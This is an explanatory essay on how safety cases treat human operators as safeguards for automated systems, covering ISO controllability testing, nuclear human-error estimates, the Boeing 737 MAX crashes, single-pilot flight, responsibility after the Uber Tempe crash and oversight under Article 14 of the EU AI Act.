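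The evidence that ISO accepts for C2 is surprisingly thin. A company can test 20 drivers in a realistic scenario, and if all of them succeed, ISO regards the rating as adequately supported. If the true share of successful drivers is *q*, the chance that *n* drivers in a row succeed is *q*ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that the test can support with 95% confidence:

*q* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

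ISO rounds this to 85%, but C2 begins at 90%. A scenario that only 89% of drivers could control would still pass the 20-driver test about one time in ten. A company would need 29 successes without a failure to demonstrate 90%, and 299 to demonstrate the 99% that C1 requires. ISO accepts that a test of that size may not be feasible and lets experts judge C1 instead, so companies are least likely to test the class that gives drivers the most credit.

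ISO's other requirements partly compensate for this. Analysts must choose the more cautious class when they have reasonable doubt. They must also specify every driver action the design relies on and the controls that make it possible, then validate their assumptions after engineers integrate the system. ISO has marked the standard for revision, and requiring stronger evidence for C2 would be a sensible first change.

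### Error rates in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of human error, a practice called human reliability analysis. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator is still influential. Analysts divide a task into steps, look up an error probability for each step, adjust it for conditions such as stress, and combine the results.

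SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, starts with an error probability of 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. Analysts multiply these by factors for available time, stress, training and several other conditions. If operators have barely enough time to diagnose a fault (a factor of 10) and are under high stress (a factor of 2), the estimate becomes

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

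The operators would then misdiagnose one fault in five. This figure is a useful warning about rushed decisions, but its precision is misleading. In an international study, about a dozen teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would perform in a nuclear simulator at Halden in Norway, and the predictions varied considerably between methods. A follow-up study in the United States found large differences even between teams that used the same method.

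Specialists in air traffic control have adapted these methods for controllers, but American and European guidance on aircraft certification has long treated the probability of crew error as impractical to calculate. If a crew could overcome a failure in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks, the manufacturer may assume that they will, which amounts to a success rate of 100%. The calculation therefore omits the uncertain estimate of human error that a nuclear one includes.

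### When the person and the machine fail together

Suppose that an automated car sometimes gets into a situation that will end in a collision unless its driver steps in. The driver has to notice the danger, decide correctly and act in time. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the driver succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77

About 23 of every 100 dangerous situations still end in a collision, so the driver cuts the accident rate to roughly a quarter. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together the steps leave much more risk than most people would guess.

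The multiplication is valid only if each number describes drivers who have completed the steps before it. Drivers who notice a danger late have less time to act, so a company cannot measure noticing in one experiment and braking in another, then multiply the results. It also needs to measure noticing under realistic conditions, because people detect far fewer failures when failures are rare.

Now suppose that fog blinds both the camera and the driver in a fifth of the dangerous situations, and that the driver then succeeds only 20% of the time.

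| Conditions | Share of dangerous situations | Driver succeeds | Collisions per 100 dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 77% | 18 |
| Fog | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| All | 100% | 66% | 34 |

The driver now cuts the collision rate only about threefold. Nearly half of the remaining collisions happen in fog, so even a driver who never failed in clear conditions would cut the rate at most sixfold. If the company instead kept the car parked whenever there was fog, the rate would fall more than fivefold with the same imperfect driver.

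The machine's failure and the driver's failure to catch it are rarely independent. Machines tend to fail in conditions that are also difficult for people, such as darkness, glare or heavy rain. The machine can also make the driver more likely to fail, by working well enough that the driver checks it less or by masking a growing fault. A safety case should therefore use the driver's success rate in the situations where the machine fails, not their success rate in ordinary driving.

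### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one fault created a hazard and also made the crew less able to deal with it. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and 346 people died.

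In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull back on the control column, adjust the trim and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight, which allows it to occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, it would have found it very hard to justify a design that depended on one sensor.

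Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the unwanted movement of the aircraft, not the false sensor reading that would cause it in service. On the accident flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to find the cause of the movement amid several alarms, most of which suggested other problems.

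According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. This was only one trial, but it should have led Boeing to run more.

Another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. An additional pilot in the cockpit may have helped them. Three crews are too few to give a success rate, but because only one of the three recovered, it is hard to justify assuming that crews will recover every time.

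Most of the changes since then require less of the pilots. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to redesign MCAS. It now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and lets the pilots control the aircraft with the column alone. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator.

A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. New airliner designs must also have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. Congress later exempted two MAX models from the alerting requirement on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, mainly to limit the danger from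 faults that stay hidden until another fault occurs.

The NTSB had made a more ambitious request, for better methods of validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. Designing out the need for a fast response is usually safer, but it cannot remove every such assumption. None of these changes replaced the assumption of correct crew action with a measured success rate.

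### One pilot at the controls

European regulators have been more demanding about a proposal to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. Airbus and Dassault had both shown interest in the proposal, which would let airlines fly long routes with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In 2025 it concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it was, with current cockpit designs.

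The research found that the lone pilot might become drowsy or incapacitated, or need the toilet, and would have nobody to check their actions. The resting pilot, if woken in an emergency, would be groggy and would not know what had happened. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that in a crisis it can take people 10 minutes to notice a problem, understand it and act correctly. This is a general observation rather than a measurement of airline crews, but it shows why a sleeping pilot is a weak backup.

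How much safety the second pilot adds depends on how independent the two pilots are. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a formula for this. If one person has missed a problem and the second is highly dependent on the first, the second person's chance of also missing it is

(1 + *N*)/2

where *N* is the chance that the second person would miss it if working independently. With *N* at 1%, this comes to 50.5%. Suppose that each pilot working alone would miss 1 problem in 100. Two independent pilots would both miss only 1 in 10,000, but two highly dependent pilots would both miss about 1 in 200. Removing one pilot would then multiply the missed problems by 100 in the first case and only double them in the second.

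The formula rests on expert judgement rather than measurements of real crews, so it cannot settle the argument. It does show that two pilots are not automatically two safeguards, because they may share the same training, look at the same faulty display or defer to each other. EASA's conclusion places the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot, but does not establish that flying with one pilot is dangerous. Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have benefited from a similar test.

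### Writing the argument down

A safety case can argue for the role a person plays much as it argues for a brake or a sensor. The argument needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, evidence for the claim, a list of the conditions under which it holds, and checks that those conditions still hold once the system is in service. The following example is for a safety driver in a test car.

| Part of the argument | Example |
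|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and below 50 km/h, the safety driver prevents at least 90% of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause |
| Evidence | Track trials in which the car fails without warning after a long, uneventful drive |
| Assumptions | Shifts last two hours at most, the driver has no other duties, and the car's own emergency braking stays on |
| In-service checks | Staff review cabin recordings every week, replay takeovers in a simulator and repeat the track trials every few months |
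| Response to a failed check | The company stops testing, or adds a second person, until it has new evidence |

The assumptions are the most useful part, because managers can make them false without changing the car. Uber, for example, gave its safety drivers the job of making notes as well as watching the road. Under a safety case like this one, that change would have required a new argument before the next test drive.

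The company also has to decide what result would count as a failed check. If it repeats the track trial with 30 drivers and the claim of 90% is only just true, about three drivers should fail. Seven or more would fail by chance less than 3% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to withdraw the claim. The company should run these trials on a track with soft obstacles, because counting failures on public roads would mean waiting for people to get hurt.

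Monkhouse's argument for shared control helps find claims a manufacturer has left unstated. If, in her record of responsibilities, the driver is responsible for safe steering but the machine does the monitoring, the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case how the driver would learn of a problem, or change the design if it can't.

#### The work around the machine

Even a good test of one driver and one car leaves out the organisation around them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Only one, which adapted an AI platform for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method to understand the wider work system. The researchers on that project observed and interviewed people to learn how tasks, tools, staff, surroundings and organisation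 affected each other.

Another project predicted how drivers would respond when a car asked them to take over. Its final report called the result "human-centred", but Preston and colleagues disagree because the project concentrated on the driver's interaction with the car. They want developers to also consider factors such as workload, staffing and competence. For example, an autonomous system in intensive care might work well but draw nurses away from the bedside, where they would have noticed other problems.

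Preston and colleagues judged the projects afterwards, by a standard that many were not designed to meet, and some were early research into algorithms. The count therefore shows a gap in the methods, but it does not show that any of these systems was unsafe. The gap matters more once a company puts its system into use, as the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut showed.

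#### When the assumptions expire

An argument about people can also become false while the design stays the same, because staff gain experience or leave, fleets grow, and operators find new ways to use a tool. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes a way to keep the safety case current. Analysts use two diagrams to examine how features of the design help people anticipate events and stay in control across a range of scenarios. They record the resulting claims and the context in which each holds.

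Analysts then repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever a signal from operations suggests that an assumption no longer holds. Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic lights show why both are needed. Analysts might have noticed in a scheduled review that the requests no longer suited a much larger fleet, but on the day of the power cut only a live signal could have helped. The hardest part for a company is probably choosing signals that appear before anyone is in danger.

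### Who answers for the failure?

A safety case assigns tasks to people, and after an accident others will ask whether they did them. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, separate four meanings of responsibility that such discussions often confuse:

- **Role responsibility** is a duty that comes with a job, such as watching the road.
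- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to what happened.
- **Moral responsibility** here means being answerable, so that others may reasonably ask for a justification. A good answer can show that the person deserves no blame.
- **Legal responsibility** can bring punishment or an obligation to pay compensation.

The method begins with a diagram of every person, institution and AI system involved, and the tasks and resources that connect them. Analysts then mark possible or actual failures on a second diagram, using words such as "late" or "insufficient", and work out which kinds of responsibility follow. An AI system can have only causal responsibility, because it has no agency and cannot justify itself.

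Ryan and colleagues applied this to the Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

| Who or what | Task | Failure | Responsibility after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Analyse the risks, develop the software, train and monitor drivers | Insufficient risk analysis and monitoring | Answerable; prosecutors found no criminal liability, and the company settled with the family |
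| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Late warning | Causal only |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and intervene | Insufficient monitoring, late intervention | Answerable; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 |
| Pedestrian | Watch for traffic and follow the rules of the road | Crossed outside a crosswalk | Causal |

The diagrams connect these failures. Uber's weak risk analysis led to poor requirements for the software, the software then warned the driver too late, and her supervisors did not notice that she had stopped watching the road. Each failure left her with more of the risk. The driver was easy to identify, but no individual at Uber appears in the model, because so many people contributed that the published accounts do not show who made which decision. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

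#### Operators as "liability sinks"

The doctor Tom Lawton and his colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI, taking the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. Ryan and colleagues extend this concern to operators in general. If they are right, a human supervisor may protect a company's legal position better than they protect the public.

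The Tempe crash is an awkward example because the driver broke a clear rule, but the company had also removed other safeguards. Holding her accountable for her own conduct doesn't mean that she alone should be held accountable.

A medical example fits the charge better. Ryan and colleagues analysed an AI tool under development that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of complications such as a heart attack. In the training data, records from patients with little deprivation outnumbered those from highly deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 15% of the data was missing for the highly deprived patients, compared with 5% for the others. The tool may therefore be wrong more often for deprived patients. A doctor who sees only "high" or "low" cannot know this, but would have to answer for the treatment.

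Because of this analysis, Ryan and colleagues added a task for the developer, who must compensate for the missing data as far as possible and disclose the remaining risk. This is a better use of the method than explaining an old accident, because it gives the work to someone who can do it before anyone is harmed. A doctor who knows about the weakness also has a good reason to disagree with the tool.

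Ryan and colleagues explain that a safety case can later be used in court to establish who had which duty. A statement that "the driver will intervene" could therefore help to convict a driver who had no realistic chance of intervening. A company should claim that people will do something only if it has evidence that they can.

The method is largely untested. Ryan and colleagues report encouraging comments from experts but have not tried it on a real safety case. The diagrams also do not measure how much each party contributed, so a small omission can look the same as a decisive one.

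### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, because a company can appoint an overseer, train them and give them a screen without making anyone safer. They distinguish three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: a person may take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

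This standard also counts the harm that overseers cause. Suppose that an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and that the overseer corrects 66 of the errors, the same success rate as the driver in the fog example. The overseer also wrongly overrules 0.5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds about 50 new errors and brings the total to 84. If all errors do equal harm, the overseer reduces harm by only 16%, whereas an assessment that counted only the corrections would report a 66% reduction.

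To measure how much harm an overseer prevents, a company has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the overseer. This is fairly easy for frequent decisions that experts can check later, such as readings of medical scans. It is much harder for rare disasters, just as it is hard for researchers to count the accidents that pilots avert. There, companies will have to rely on simulations, planted errors and near misses, and should admit that these are substitutes for direct measurement.

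Gaube and colleagues also want oversight to operate at several levels. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, and a compliance officer can require retraining. The radiologist sees one patient at a time and would struggle to notice that the AI had become slightly worse over six months. Dividing the work only helps if someone has the time and authority to act on what each level finds.

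Johnsen and Park prefer the broader goal of "meaningful human control", which they define as people's ability to control a whole system and avoid accidents, within human limits. They rank removing a hazard as the best remedy and put training and procedures near the bottom. By that ranking, a safety case that addresses every weakness with more operator training relies on one of the weaker remedies.

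#### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

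- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

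These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

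Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A provider might satisfy much of its wording with a clear display, a warning about overreliance and a stop button. The standard that Gaube and colleagues propose would require evidence that these features had prevented harm.

Article 14 also does not apply directly to most cars, aircraft, ships and trains, which have their own European safety rules. Under the Act, the EU must instead take Article 14 and similar requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. For now, a safety case that relies on a driver or pilot as a safeguard has to meet each industry's own standards, including ISO's criterion of 20 successful test drivers and the aviation assumption that a competent crew will respond correctly.
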